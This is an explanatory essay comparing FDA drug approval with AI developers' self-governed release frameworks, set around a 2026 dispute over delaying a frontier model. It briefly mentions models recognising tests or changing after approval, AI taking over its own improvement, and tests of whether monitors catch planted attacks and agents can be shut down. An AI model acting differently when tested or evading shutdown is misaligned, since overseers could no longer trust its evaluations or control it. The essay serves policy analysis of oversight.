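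Drug approval is the best-known system of this kind. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on successively larger groups of volunteers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results justify selling it. The company has to supply the evidence, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is incomplete. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, asked for more safety data on thalidomide, and she kept asking for over a year. Doctors in other countries then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, and it never went on general sale in the United States.

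However, the company that wanted to sell thalidomide had already given it to American doctors to try on their patients, and some of the women who took it had babies with the same defects. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials as well as for sales. Rules that apply only to the release of AI models have the same gap, because developers use their models long before they release them.

| | New drugs in the United States | AI developers' own frameworks |
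|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Congress and the FDA | The developer |
| Who judges the evidence | The FDA | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| What happens if evidence is missing | The company can't sell the drug | The developer decides whether to wait |
| What an approval covers | Treatment of particular conditions | Almost any use that the developer doesn't block |

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release if a model has "high" abilities in a dangerous field, and during development too if those abilities are "critical". An internal group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

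Astra's release shows what such a framework can do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, treating missing evidence as a reason to wait. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 1 September that the model had reached the critical threshold. OpenAI still planned a broad release soon, but would at first give the strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers. The delay led to a more specific restriction, which is how conditional deployment should work. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the results itself, so it could have decided otherwise.

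Anthropic announced in August that its most capable models needed no pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. METR later agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Under a rule like the FDA's, that lack of evidence alone could have made Anthropic wait. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise would be worth more if he said what evidence would convince him of that.

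### Who judges the evidence

Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit that holds every company to the same speed can protect whichever one is ahead. When OpenAI decided in September to scrap its Astra 6.1 model, Transformer, the magazine that published Bengio's appeal, ran a headline calling this a good decision that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make.

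Amodei agrees that companies shouldn't make the final decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also slow progress at the frontier and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

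Leaving the judgment to government has weaknesses too. In the Axios article *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access. But founder Siméon Campos warned that AI companies could game the benchmarks such rules would need. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the standard while keeping the test questions secret. It would also need to avoid becoming too strict, since the public is more likely to blame it for an accident it allowed than for a benefit it delayed.

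The comparison with drugs, like the one with accounting, fails where models recognise tests or change after approval. Drug trials can also measure whether patients recover, but no trial can measure how often a model causes a catastrophe. A law requiring proof that this risk is below one in a million would amount to a ban, because no developer can currently supply that proof. Almost any model could meet a requirement for only "adequate safeguards".

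A regulator could avoid both extremes by asking for evidence for narrower claims. For example, it could require a developer to show that its monitors catch a stated share of planted attacks, and that people can shut down the model's agents within a stated time. Failing such a test would be a clear reason to delay deployment, though passing wouldn't prove the model safe.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate. They could plant flaws in models and measure how many more flaws evaluators find with an extra three months. Records of past delays could show whether rivals used the time to catch up or slowed down too. Tests of a model's abilities can narrow the range of plausible answers to how soon it could cause a global catastrophe, though nobody can run an experiment to find out.

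Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that delaying AI by a year causes 100,000 deaths because cures arrive later, but lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, the delay prevents 80,000 deaths on average, fewer than it causes. Someone who only counts expected deaths among people alive today would oppose it. Someone who also cares about the generations who would never be born, or who thinks no company may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, could support it.

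Bengio writes that Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council much like his own, saying in effect that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, this principle can't settle whether to slow deployment, because waiting also carries risks. Amodei's November essay is closer to how people make such decisions in practice. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but the right choices can make them very small.

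A disagreement that seems to be about values can turn out to be about facts. Swenson reports that last year Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. He still builds AI, partly because he believes that a halt is infeasible and that careful developers can lower the risk by taking part, and not necessarily because he cares less about catastrophe than Bengio does. If he were convinced that every leading country would stop, that part of his case would disappear, although he would still have to weigh the lost benefits. To convince him, governments would need a way to check that no one was secretly training a stronger model, and current audits are far from providing that.
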